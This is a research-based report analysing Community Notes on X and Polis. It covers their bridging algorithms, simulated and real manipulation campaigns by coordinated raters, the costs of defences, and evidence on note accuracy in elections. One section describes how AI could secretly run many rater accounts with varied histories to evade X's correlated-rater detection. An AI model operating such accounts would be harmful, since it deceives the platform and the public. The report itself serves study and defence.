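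This happens because the model fits a line through the ratings and uses its height at the centre of the viewpoint axis as the note score. When all the support comes from +0.5, the fit treats it mainly as appeal to that side, so the line falls towards the centre with a slope of 0.83. If the note did appeal mainly to that side, someone even further out should like it too. When that person dislikes it, the ten supporters' approval is better explained by something other than their viewpoint, so the slope drops to 0.10 and the height at the centre rises.

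This happens only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new one is more extreme in the same direction. Selvam and colleagues describe such cases as rare. The jump would also be much smaller under X's current penalties, and X wouldn't show Note C without support from the other side. The effect is still undesirable because an honest rater who rejects a note may be helping it.

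### Keeping a good note hidden

Attackers can hide a note without posing as anyone else. Four out of five raters in each camp support Note B, which scores 0.52 in the simplified model. If three more people at −0.5 rate it not helpful, its score falls to 0.39.

The viewpoint term accounts for one-sided hostility just as it does one-sided support. Without the penalties, no number of hostile ratings from that camp could push Note B below 0.2, so they could not give it the status "not helpful", which requires a negative score. But the public already can't see a note at 0.2. Requiring approval from both camps therefore lets one camp easily block a note, even though it makes it hard for that camp to force one through.

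Selvam and colleagues repeated their calculation for notes already on display and found that a handful of hostile ratings could bring many of them below the threshold. Under X's rules, a displayed note must sometimes fall below 0.39, rather than 0.40, before it loses its status, which makes hiding it slightly harder. However, X's tag rule can raise the threshold to 0.50, which makes hiding a note easier because attackers could agree in advance on a reason for disliking it.

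In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what hostile raters could do to the system as a whole. Real data don't show which notes deserved to be shown or which raters were honest, so they simulated notes with a true helpfulness and slant, and raters with a true leniency and viewpoint. These values, with some randomness, determined the ratings. The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, distributed in the same uneven way as on X. They then ran the Community Notes algorithm on the ratings and compared the notes it published with those that deserved publication, meaning a true helpfulness above 0.40 and a slant of less than 0.5 in either direction.

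The algorithm performed well when 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes. It withheld only 1.3% of deserving notes, and 7% of the notes it published were undeserving. With realistically sparse ratings, it withheld more than 40% of deserving notes in every condition the researchers plotted, although they reported 30–40% for the most favourable condition. It withheld over 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency. Both kinds of error increased when raters concentrated on notes from their own side and decreased when they concentrated on notes from the other side.

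In the worst condition, where the notes were highly polarized, nearly 80% of published notes were undeserving. This is partly because a strongly slanted note is defined as undeserving, however helpful it is. When most notes are slanted, very few deserve publication, and a small number of wrongly published notes can outnumber them. The algorithm rarely published more than 20% of the undeserving notes.

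Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated honestly except on notes that deserved publication, which they rated as if they didn't. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published none of the deserving notes, and everything it did publish was undeserving. When the bad raters misbehaved only 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to produce the same result.

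The researchers attribute the breakdown to the filter that drops raters who often disagree with the first round of results. The filter caught most bad raters when there were few of them, but above about 12% they shifted those first results and the filter no longer caught most of them. This explanation is doubtful because the results in the paper's supplement are similar with the filter switched off. In the tests with coordinated bad raters, most of the raters the filter removed were honest.

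Coordinated bad raters attacked only notes that slanted one way. Suppressing all the targeted notes took about 20% of raters, and the algorithm went from publishing about 20% of those notes to publishing 1%. Notes slanting the other way were unaffected, so the public would have seen corrections of only one side. Under the least favourable mix of polarization and selective rating, 5% of raters could hide 90% of the deserving notes they targeted.

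Twelve percent of X's raters would be about 138,000 accounts, which at $3 each would cost more than $400,000 a month. But the average simulated note had 92 ratings, so 12% of raters means about 11 hostile ratings per note, close to the number Selvam and colleagues found sufficient to move many individual notes. A group targeting a few notes may therefore need only a dozen accounts, far fewer than it would need to break the whole system.

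The simulation is harsher than reality in some respects. Its bad raters always know which notes deserve publication, and Truong and colleagues describe only the core model, its thresholds and the rater filter. Their description leaves out X's detection of correlated raters, its check on very active raters, the minimum support it requires from each side, and population sampling. Detecting correlated raters would help most against this attack, because it can remove hostile ratings. The others are mainly extra tests that a note must pass before X displays it, so they can't protect a good note from hostile ratings.

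### Attempts on the live system

Journalists have documented attempts to hide notes on X. Indicator identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. The accounts repeatedly submitted notes arguing that no correction was necessary, sometimes with identical wording. They also voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

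Across 84 posts, an unusually high proportion of visible corrective notes lost their visible status. Indicator says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. It doesn't know who ran the five accounts, and it acknowledges that their arguments were sometimes right and their efforts sometimes failed. Other people were also rating the notes, so the accounts may not have caused every removal.

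CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a more open campaign. Shadow of Ezra, an account with more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram, had claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. A note correcting the claim reached Helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. The timing suggests the appeal worked but doesn't prove it. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

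Elon Musk, who owns X, also claimed in February 2025 that governments and traditional news organisations were increasingly gaming Community Notes. Fortune (2025) reports that he gave no evidence and had apparently objected to notes on his own posts and on posts about Ukraine.

Neither Indicator nor CJR describes accounts posing as opponents to get a false note shown. Selvam and colleagues say they wanted to find such weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and they cite no real-world example. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because a successful synthetic consensus would look like real agreement.

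### The influence of the most active raters

A minority of accounts also has a large influence without coordination. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters cast about 80% of them. The most active raters were also the most politically one-sided, and the top tenth tended to favour Republican posts over Democratic ones. The researchers inferred partisanship from how people rated notes on each party's posts, so someone who merely concentrated on one party's mistakes could look partisan.

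To measure these raters' influence, Nudo and colleagues deleted their ratings and ran X's published algorithm again. When they removed the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their Helpful status, and 7,768 notes that had been rated not helpful changed status. The researchers then removed 10,000 raters, or about 0.8% of the total (the paper mistakenly prints 0.007%). Of the notes rated not helpful in either the original run or this one, only 69% had that status in both.

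These runs show how sensitive the results are to a few people, but they don't simulate an attack. Some notes may have lost their status simply because they had fewer ratings left. Deleting the same number of ratings at random would have helped separate the two effects, but the researchers don't report such a comparison. They also let the algorithm rescore old notes, although X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks.

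### Defences and their costs

X already guards against dependence on its most active raters by recalculating each note's score without the top 0.1%, which would be about 1,300 people in Nudo and colleagues' data. If the new score is too low, the note needs more ratings. Selvam and colleagues discuss this and several other defences, some that X uses and some that it could adopt.

| Defence | Effect on an attacker | Cost or limitation |
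|---|---|---|
| Detecting correlated raters | Exposes accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together | Is weak against accounts used only once |
| Excluding the most active raters | Limits the reuse of accounts | May delay good notes |
| Requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side | Blocks notes with almost no support on one side | Adds little work for accounts already posing as both sides |
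| Stricter identity checks | Makes accounts more expensive | Excludes some genuine contributors |
| Tests to block automated rating | Make each rating take longer | Also slow down honest raters |
| A higher threshold or more ratings | Requires more accounts | Delays or hides good notes |
| More than one viewpoint axis | Makes it harder to imitate diverse raters | May count differences in tone or humour as political divisions |

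Most of these defences slow the system down or make it harder to join. Late corrections reach fewer readers, so a defence that delays every note partly achieves what an attacker wants.

Selvam and colleagues therefore favour population sampling, which X introduced before they published their paper. Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also asks some of them for ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed, and attackers can't choose which notes X asks them about. The system calculates a second score from only the requested ratings. If the two scores differ too much, it doesn't give the note Helpful status.

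If X asked 1% of eligible raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get ten of them into the sample. By the paper's formula, the cost of manipulating one note would rise from $30.50 to about $3,000. This is the best case, because X still counts unsolicited ratings in the main score and blocks only notes with a large gap. The second score is also unreliable if few people respond to X's requests.

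According to Selvam and colleagues, population sampling can stop X from showing a note but can't restore one that attackers have hidden. The same seems to be true of the way X recently extended its detection of coordinated writers and raters. In the announcement quoted by Social Media Today, X says the system "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". (Social Media Today adds that X treats the coordinated ratings as if they came from one user, but the quoted statement doesn't say this.) X's defences are therefore strongest against faked agreement meant to get notes shown, while the campaigns that journalists have documented tried to hide notes.

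Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes that slant one way, which would be a sign of coordinated suppression. They acknowledge that this is difficult because the algorithm estimates a note's slant less accurately during an attack.

X's openness also helps attackers, who can use its public code and ratings to estimate every rater's viewpoint and test an attack in private. Selvam and colleagues conclude that X couldn't make this preparation much harder without becoming less transparent. But all three research teams relied on the same openness to find these weaknesses. If X stopped publishing the data, attackers could still organise on Telegram, and outsiders would find it much harder to measure the results.

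### Manipulating a Polis conversation

Polis has a similar weakness, because it also infers opinion groups from votes, which people can fake. In the earlier example, statement X had 95% support in a group of 800 people but only 10% in a group of 200, and scored 0.10. If 100 fake participants joined the large group and agreed with X, its score would stay at 0.10. But if they voted like the small group on every other statement and agreed with X, its score would rise to 0.38.

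It would be even easier to sink a statement. Statement Y had 70% support in both groups and scored 0.49. Suppose 50 fake participants voted so differently from everyone else that Polis put them in their own group. If they all rejected Y, its score would fall to 0.01. The fake group would have the same near-veto that protects real minorities. These figures come from the formula, not from a test of the software, and Polis might not recognise such a small bloc as a separate group.

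By default, Polis also has weaker identity checks than Community Notes, since it usually recognises people by a browser cookie rather than a phone number. A conversation's vulnerability therefore depends mainly on its organisers. Anthropic recruited and screened the 1,002 people who voted on its public constitution, so an attacker would have had to get into the sample. Open consultations like those in Taiwan and Bowling Green are easier to enter.

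Organisers can also examine the votes after a conversation closes, remove suspicious participants and recalculate the groups. By contrast, X has to decide within hours whether to show a Community Note, and it displays the result automatically. In vTaiwan, the public meeting gave people another chance to question a demand that nobody in the room supported. These protections depend on trusting the organisers, who can distort the result by choosing which statements to accept.

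### Cheap AI-run accounts

Purnell notes that X marks its official AI note writers in the public data, and X doesn't let them rate notes. The greater danger is AI that secretly operates ordinary rater accounts. Selvam and colleagues know of no community notes service with a public interface for submitting ratings, but they expect that automation could cut the cost of each rating to almost zero.

In the $80.50 estimate above, ratings account for $50.50 and phone plans for $30. AI could eliminate most of the rating cost but not the phone cost, so X's phone requirement would become the main financial barrier. AI might help attackers more by making their accounts harder to detect than by saving them money. X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in the same way, and people running dozens of accounts by hand are likely to repeat themselves. An AI system could give each account a long, varied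 rating history. Truong and colleagues also warn that using language models to help people write notes could make coordination easier. Neither they nor Selvam and colleagues tested AI-run raters, so the size of the threat is unknown.

Population sampling should hold up better than detection against such accounts, because it doesn't depend on distinguishing people from software. An attacker would still need to control enough verified accounts that X would ask several of them about the same note. An open Polis conversation that identifies participants only by cookie lacks this barrier, so organisers who expect interference would need to verify participants or recruit them directly.

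## Whether notes that win cross-group agreement are accurate

Genuine raters from opposing camps can still agree on a note that is wrong. The note's score is based only on how helpful raters find it, and the calculation does not check the note against the facts.

Raters can also give reasons from a list, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reproduces. Raters who reject a note can say that it contains incorrect information, but those who approve one have no option to say that it is correct. They can say that it cites good sources, is easy to understand, addresses the post's claim, adds context or uses neutral language. Accuracy affects the score only if raters notice errors and mark notes down for them.

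### When agreement is evidence of truth

Approval is evidence of accuracy if people approve accurate notes more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose contributors write 100 accurate notes and 100 inaccurate ones, and each of two camps approves 80% of the accurate notes and 40% of the inaccurate ones. Before anyone rates it, a note has a 50% chance of being accurate. The first camp approves 80 accurate notes and 40 inaccurate ones, so its approval raises the chance to 67%.

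The value of the second camp's approval depends on whether the two camps make the same mistakes.

| How the second camp judges | Accurate notes both approve | Inaccurate notes both approve | Chance that a note both approve is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Copies the first camp half the time | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| Always reaches the same verdict | 80 | 40 | 67% |

Each independent approval doubles the odds that a note is accurate, because 80% is twice 40%. The first approval raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, and the second raises them to 4:1. If the camps share all their errors, the second approval leaves the odds at 2:1.

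The best reason to expect bridging to favour accurate notes is that people are less critical of notes that suit them. Suppose a note favours one camp, whose members approve 90% of accurate notes of this kind and 75% of inaccurate ones, while members of the other camp approve 50% of the accurate notes and 10% of the inaccurate ones. If people judge independently and the note starts with a 50% chance of being accurate, two approvals from the favoured camp raise that chance to only 59%, while one from each camp raises it to 86%, because approval from someone with a motive to object is much more informative.

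People who disagree on one question can still rely on the same source, share a prejudice or be swayed by confident prose, so a note they agree on may be wrong. They may also be on the same side of a division that the model leaves out. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines whether X's algorithm discards a second axis of disagreement. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds requires judgments to be independent as well as diverse, and that people who see one another's opinions tend to follow the trend.

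### How accurate displayed notes are

The most direct evidence comes from a study of COVID-19 vaccine notes that Allen, Ayers and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. The Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 657 of the 45,783 notes the researchers collected from December 2022 to December 2023 dealt with vaccination. Evaluators working with an infectious-disease physician and a virologist checked a random sample, which CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* puts at 205 notes.

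The evaluators judged 97.5% of the 205 sampled notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. The partially accurate notes dealt with conclusions that scientists still debate. About half the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets, and 7% relied on sources such as blogs and tabloids.

This is a very good result, but with one inaccurate note in 205, the true rate of inaccurate notes could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. CIDRAP reports that the reviewers agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before they resolved their differences. Two reviewers who each marked a random 97.5% of notes as accurate would agree about 95% of the time, so the 96% figure is weak evidence of how reliably the reviewers could spot a bad note.

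The subject also made accurate notes easier to write. Half of the notes concerned side effects attributed to the vaccines and 37% concerned conspiracy theories. Nimit Desai, one of the researchers, said the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation". People writing notes on a politician's motives, or on a battle still under way, have no comparable body of research to cite.

Measured accuracy can also depend on when notes are sampled. A note can lose its Helpful status after later ratings and disappear from public view (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026). If raters tend to remove inaccurate notes, a sample taken afterwards will look more accurate than the full set of notes that readers saw.

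Comparing displayed notes with the work of professional fact-checkers would test accuracy on a wider range of subjects, but few studies make this comparison directly. Bertani and colleagues write that Community Notes can be about as accurate as professionals, but the two papers they cite study crowdsourced fact-checking in general, so they don't establish how accurate the notes on X are.

Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another, so a note that contradicts one fact-checker's verdict isn't necessarily wrong. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites an experiment by Renault and colleagues in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed 59.3% of the time. Grok, the AI assistant on X, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time.

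Wack and Warren used Grok as the standard for accuracy. They collected posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok to verify, and checked whether each had a note. Grok classified about 9,800 of these posts as true, and fewer than 2% of those displayed a note calling them misleading. This suggests that Community Notes rarely attaches a correction to an accurate post.

However, this does not show that displayed notes are rarely wrong. Only 968 posts in the sample had a displayed note. If the true figure were close to 2%, almost 200 of them, or a fifth, would be posts that Grok judged true. Some of those notes could still be right, because Grok makes mistakes and a true statement can mislead. Wack and Warren had an AI system from Perplexity check a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts, and it agreed with 84.2% of those it could resolve.

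### How much notes depend on professional fact-checkers

Note writers can also cite fact-checkers' work. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) analysed the links in 664,000 English notes written between January 2021 and January 2025. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) did the same for 671,358 notes in 79 languages from September 2024 to June 2025. The last two figures in the right-hand column are derived from the rates that Stewart and colleagues report.

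| Notes linking to a professional fact-checker | Borenstein and colleagues | Stewart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | At least 5% | 3.2% |
| Helpful notes | 7% | About 5% |
| Not helpful notes | 1% | About 1% |

The first column is higher partly because Borenstein and colleagues used a broader definition, which included newspapers' fact-checking pages and any web address containing a phrase like "fact-check". Stewart and colleagues counted only the 185 organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network, a professional body, had certified or was recertifying. Borenstein and colleagues also left out notes defending a post and notes about advertising, spam or phishing.

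Despite the similar figures, the two groups reach nearly opposite conclusions. Borenstein and colleagues write that successful community moderation "heavily relies on professional fact-checking", while Stewart and colleagues call the reliance "minimal". Neither description is quite right. Counting links to fact-checks understates the reliance, since a writer can read a fact-check and then cite only its sources. But 93% of the Helpful notes in the English data contain no such link, which makes it hard to accept Borenstein and colleagues' further claim that writers can't produce high-quality notes independently of fact-checkers.

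Notes depend more on fact-checkers when a claim takes a lot of research to refute. Borenstein and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify 8,000 posts and their notes. Half of the notes cited a fact-checker, and 44% of those concerned a conspiracy theory or another broad narrative, compared with 22% of the rest. Note writers could often deal with a misleading photograph by finding the original, but a professional investigation was more useful to them when a post drew on a long-running story about vaccines or stolen elections.

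Notes that cite fact-checkers also reach Helpful status more often, at 12.7% compared with 8.1% for other notes in Stewart and colleagues' data. The gap was widest in Japanese, at 25% compared with about 12% for Japanese notes overall. In Italian the rate was lower, at 6.9% compared with 8.0%, but only 360 Italian notes cited a certified fact-checker, so the difference amounts to about four notes.

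These figures don't prove that notes citing fact-checkers are more accurate. Raters may favor notes that cite a familiar name, or the fact-checkers may have chosen claims that were easy to refute. Borenstein and colleagues also found that these notes drew more praise for good sources and more complaints about missing or unreliable ones, so not every rater trusts fact-checkers.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy when raters rely on the same source. If raters in both camps approve a note because they trust the same Snopes article, their approvals add little to the evidence in the article itself. Checking that note against Snopes's verdict would then be circular. Note writers on X would also have fewer investigations to cite if fact-checkers lost income. Stewart and colleagues report that 30% of fact-checking organisations expected to reduce their output after Meta decided to end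 its partnerships. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) argues that notes should complement professional fact-checking, because volunteers lack professionals' training, accountability and methods.

### Did the switch to bridging improve notes?

If bridging itself makes notes better, they should have improved around 28 February 2022, when Twitter replaced its 84% rule. Bertani and colleagues fitted the core Community Notes model separately to the eight months before that date and the seven months after it, then compared the results. The two periods included 8,805 English notes in total.

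Raters and notes both became less polarized after the switch. Their viewpoint factors had formed two distinct clusters, one on each side of the axis, and these clusters became less pronounced (p < 0.001 for both raters and notes). The note scores didn't change significantly (p = 0.645).

Bertani and colleagues also mapped who had approved or rejected whose notes, without using the viewpoint factors. They scored how closely contributors split into two opposing blocs, from 0 for what random approvals and rejections would produce to 1 for a perfect division. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors were rejecting one another's notes more often, but less consistently along partisan lines. Both changes also appeared when the researchers limited the second period to people active in the first.

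They suggest that contributors may have rejected more notes as an easy way to earn the rating record they needed before they could write notes. That is unlikely because, according to Alimohammadi and colleagues, Twitter introduced this requirement in September 2022, the last month of the period.

Bertani and colleagues drew 80 notes at random from each period and recruited ten outside evaluators per note to say whether it was helpful. Each note's score was the percentage who said yes minus the percentage who said no. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, which means the share who found a note helpful rose from about 58% to 64%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

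Bertani and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. In their results section, they report that note quality stayed the same and that the outside evaluation found no significant difference. In their discussion, they write that the switch was associated with "higher note helpfulness" and may have improved quality. The data are consistent with an improvement but don't demonstrate one.

The test was also too small to rule out an improvement. If the true effect were as large as the observed one, a comparison of 80 notes with 80 would detect it only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 270 notes from each period. The unchanged note scores are inconclusive too, because part of any general improvement would appear in the model's global mean and rater leniency terms instead.

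Even a significant result wouldn't have shown that the algorithm chose better notes, although Bertani and colleagues present the evaluation as a test of this. They sampled notes regardless of status, so the comparison mostly reflects what people wrote, not what Twitter displayed. The evaluators also judged helpfulness rather than accuracy. Because Twitter changed the rule for everyone at once, other developments could have caused the differences, such as the number of raters more than doubling between the two periods.

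### Judging raters by the consensus

In September 2022, Twitter began requiring new contributors to build up a record of ratings that match the final results. This is a form of what Alimohammadi and colleagues call consensus-based auditing. They looked for signs that it leads people to guess the result instead of judging the note.

They reran the Community Notes model on data from before and after 1 October 2022, shortly after the change.

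| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side of the axis | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between shared viewpoint and rating, among 1,202 established raters | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The share of their ratings that minority raters gave to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Raters might do this to protect their record, because the outcome of a controversial note is harder to guess.

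Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the incentive with a simple formula:

Reported rating = ρ × own judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

ρ is the weight a rater gives to their own opinion. If a rater privately puts a note at 0.2 and expects a consensus of 0.8, a ρ of 0.5 produces a rating of 0.5. If ρ falls to 0.25, the rating rises to 0.65. The researchers assume that ρ is lower for controversial notes, and prove that the model then cannot reliably recover raters' true opinions. In the example with two camps, copying half of the verdicts reduced the chance that a jointly approved note was accurate from 80% to 72%. Consensus-based auditing could weaken agreement as evidence of accuracy in the same way, even without manipulation.

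The evidence that this happened is suggestive but not conclusive. Twitter made notes visible to all its American users that same October, and relaxed its definition of helpfulness at around that time. The model also became much worse at predicting ratings a week ahead, with its average squared error rising by 76%. This fits the theory poorly, because people who all guessed the same outcome should have become easier to predict.

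Bertani and colleagues found that viewpoint factors became less polarized earlier in 2022 and interpreted this as a sign that contributors were judging notes beyond party lines. Alimohammadi and colleagues found a similar shift after September but interpreted it as conformity. Ratings alone can't show which interpretation is right, because a rater who stops being partisan and one who learns to predict which side will win can submit identical ratings.

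Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are more predictable. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each rating is from its prediction, and then refits the model with each rater's ratings weighted by 1/σ², where σ² is that rater's average squared error. A rater whose ratings typically miss the prediction by 0.2 gets a weight of 25, and one who misses by 0.4 gets 6.25. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep their influence, because the model already accounts for their viewpoint and leniency.

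On data from July 2023 to June 2024, giving more weight to raters whose ratings are easier to predict reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 6%. This method removes the direct reward for matching the consensus, but the improvement is in predicting ratings, not in identifying true notes. Predictability is also a doubtful sign of good judgment. A partisan who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other is easy to predict, so the method would give that person more weight than a careful rater who checks sources and sometimes rejects a false note that their own side likes.

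### What an accuracy rate can show

The vaccine study gives readers good reason to trust notes about COVID-19 vaccines displayed in that period. It is also evidence that opposing camps don't often approve false notes, at least where good sources are easy to find. But it can't show how much bridging contributed, because that depends on what share of all the notes written were accurate. Each row of the next table would produce the same 97.5% accuracy among displayed notes.

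| Accurate share of all notes written | How much likelier an accurate note is to be displayed than an inaccurate one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 26 times |
| 80% | About 10 times |
| 95% | About twice |
| 97.5% | No likelier |

At 97.5% accuracy, there are 39 accurate displayed notes for every inaccurate one. If 60% of all notes written were accurate, the starting ratio was 1.5 to 1, so an accurate note must have been 26 times as likely to be displayed as an inaccurate one. If 97.5% of all notes written were accurate, choosing notes at random would have done just as well.

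To tell these cases apart, experts would have to check random samples of both displayed and undisplayed notes without knowing any note's status. To isolate the effect of bridging, they would also need to check the notes that a simple supermajority rule would have chosen from the same pool. Twitter's December 2021 survey compared the two rules but didn't test whether the notes were true.

The accuracy rate of displayed notes also leaves out accurate notes that X never displayed, so a system could score 100% while displaying very few notes.

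The vaccine notes were also written before X allowed AI note writers, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of AI-written notes, especially those from AI trained to win approval.

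## Accurate claims that fail to win cross-group agreement

An accurate, well-sourced note can stay hidden because one camp rejects it. Suppose a note correctly explains that a county counted its votes properly. It is rated by 20 people at +0.5 on the viewpoint axis and 20 at −0.5, and 19 people in the first camp but only two in the second find it helpful. In the simplified model used earlier, the note scores 0.28, well short of the 0.40 it needs to pass. As with Note A, the model attributes much of the first camp's approval to shared viewpoint, so more supporters from that camp would barely help. To pass, the note needs eight supporters in the second camp.

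A slanted note that misuses a statistic could receive exactly the same ratings as an accurate one, although the second camp would have good reason to reject the slanted note. The model uses only the ratings, so it gives both notes the same score.

A post can also lack a note because nobody wrote one, or because too few people rated the one that was written. X labels a note "needs more ratings" both when few people have seen it and when hundreds of people disagree about it, so readers can't tell from the status alone whether the bridging requirement kept a note from appearing.

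### Election notes in four countries

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) looked for this effect in all 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 2025. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

They first checked what the viewpoint axis measures outside the United States, for which they needed a measure of ideology that didn't come from ratings. They collected X accounts that followed at least three members of parliament and mapped them so that accounts following the same politicians sat close together. They then used an expert survey of party positions to identify two directions on the map, one from left to right and the other reflecting hostility to elites. They had enough data in 13 countries to test whether the position of a post's author on the map predicted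 which side of the Community Notes axis a note on that post would fall on.

The algorithm's axis usually matched each country's main political division, as its designers intended. Given one note from each side of the axis, their writers' positions would identify which was which about 81% of the time on average, ranging from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on the left side of the axis, and almost as large a share of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the right. In Japan and Brazil, the axis also partly reflected attitudes to elites. Because the axis follows these divisions, agreement is hardest to reach on the subjects that define national politics.

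Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that reached Helpful status | All notes that did |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The American election notes succeeded less than half as often as notes in general, and those in the other countries about three-quarters as often. Notes about scams and impersonation did far better, succeeding 39% of the time. Kamala Harris's campaign account had a displayed note on fewer than 0.1% of the posts for which someone had proposed one, and Elon Musk's account on 3%. Both accounts' figures may be too low because they leave out deleted posts. By the time the researchers collected the data, a third of posts with a Helpful note had disappeared, compared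 with 15% of the others.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system under-moderates polarizing content "by design". Their figures show that election notes win agreement less often. But "under-moderates" implies that more of those notes deserved to appear, and they didn't check the notes' accuracy. Some election notes clearly didn't deserve to appear; Poynter (2024) looked at notes on that year's election posts and dismissed many as "banal bickering".

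Smaller studies that did judge the notes support the stronger conclusion. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) reviewed the 25 proposed notes on the 2024 US elections that had received the most votes. They judged 11 accurate and necessary, but X had displayed only two. Because all 25 had drawn so many votes, a shortage of ratings can't explain why the other nine weren't displayed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the elections and found that accurate notes were not displayed for 209 of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Crowd-Sourced Fact Checks on X Failing*. Both groups relied on their own analysts to judge which notes were accurate.

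### The Los Angeles ballot count

A claim that spread after the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 left much less room for argument. On the night of 3 June, the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. Sixty seconds later, it added the votes for a second group, which included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot during that minute, and posts on X claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes. But the two updates together gave him 21,870 votes, more than either the incumbent, Karen Bass, or the left-wing challenger Nithya Raman received. As Pratt fell from second place to third, many people cited the screenshot as evidence that the election had been stolen.

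DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate, citing sources such as the county's results page, and eight defended the claim. X displayed none of the 60. NoteTracker, a public dashboard for Community Notes data, classed nearly all of them as deadlocked rather than short of ratings. They stayed deadlocked even though the US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, had reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

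DiResta argues that one party's commitment to a belief can act as a veto on a basic fact-check. This is the clearest case on record, because the facts were simple and there were enough notes and ratings. But it covers only one rumour, and she downloaded the data on 10 June, a week after the rumour began. She also doesn't break the ratings down by viewpoint, so the partisan veto is an inference. She mentions another possible cause: the people who rate a note are mostly those who came across the post, and they may not be a diverse group.

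The case also gives a reason for caution, since the requirement that held back 51 good notes kept a bad one from the public too. The original viral post had 2.9 million views, and X's AI tool for collaborative notes drafted a note on it that confirmed the false impression. The tool had verified that news sites had displayed the figures in the screenshot, but not that the figures were complete. The incorrect versions of the note never reached Helpful status, and later versions were accurate.

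### The 2026 midterms

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the coming midterm elections. Only 13 (6.9%) displayed a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One post presented a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Dallas County as proof of fraud, and had gone more than seven months without a note. A liberal user's doctored picture of a pro-Trump billboard also had no note. A note did appear under a claim that 30 people in San Diego had registered to vote at a UPS store, explaining that the addresses belonged to homes in the same development.

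The 6.9% figure measures coverage, the share of misleading posts that display a note. The remaining posts include those whose notes failed to win agreement and any that nobody had written a note for, so bridging isn't responsible for all of the missing corrections.

Whatever the reason a note is missing, its absence gives a reader almost no evidence that a post is accurate. In Wack and Warren's data, at least 98% of posts that Grok judged true had no corrective note, and in NewsGuard's sample 93% of false posts had none. If both rates applied to a claim that a reader thought equally likely to be true or false, seeing no note would lower the chance that it was false from 50% to about 49%.

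Notes on election fraud can still succeed. On election day, 3 November, posts claimed that FBI agents had found 20,000 forged ballots in a Houston warehouse, all marked for Democrats. The FBI said there had been no such raid. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, says a note appeared beneath the first post, which had more than 400,000 views. But there were over 15,000 posts about the story on X, and a note on one post doesn't reach people who see only the others.

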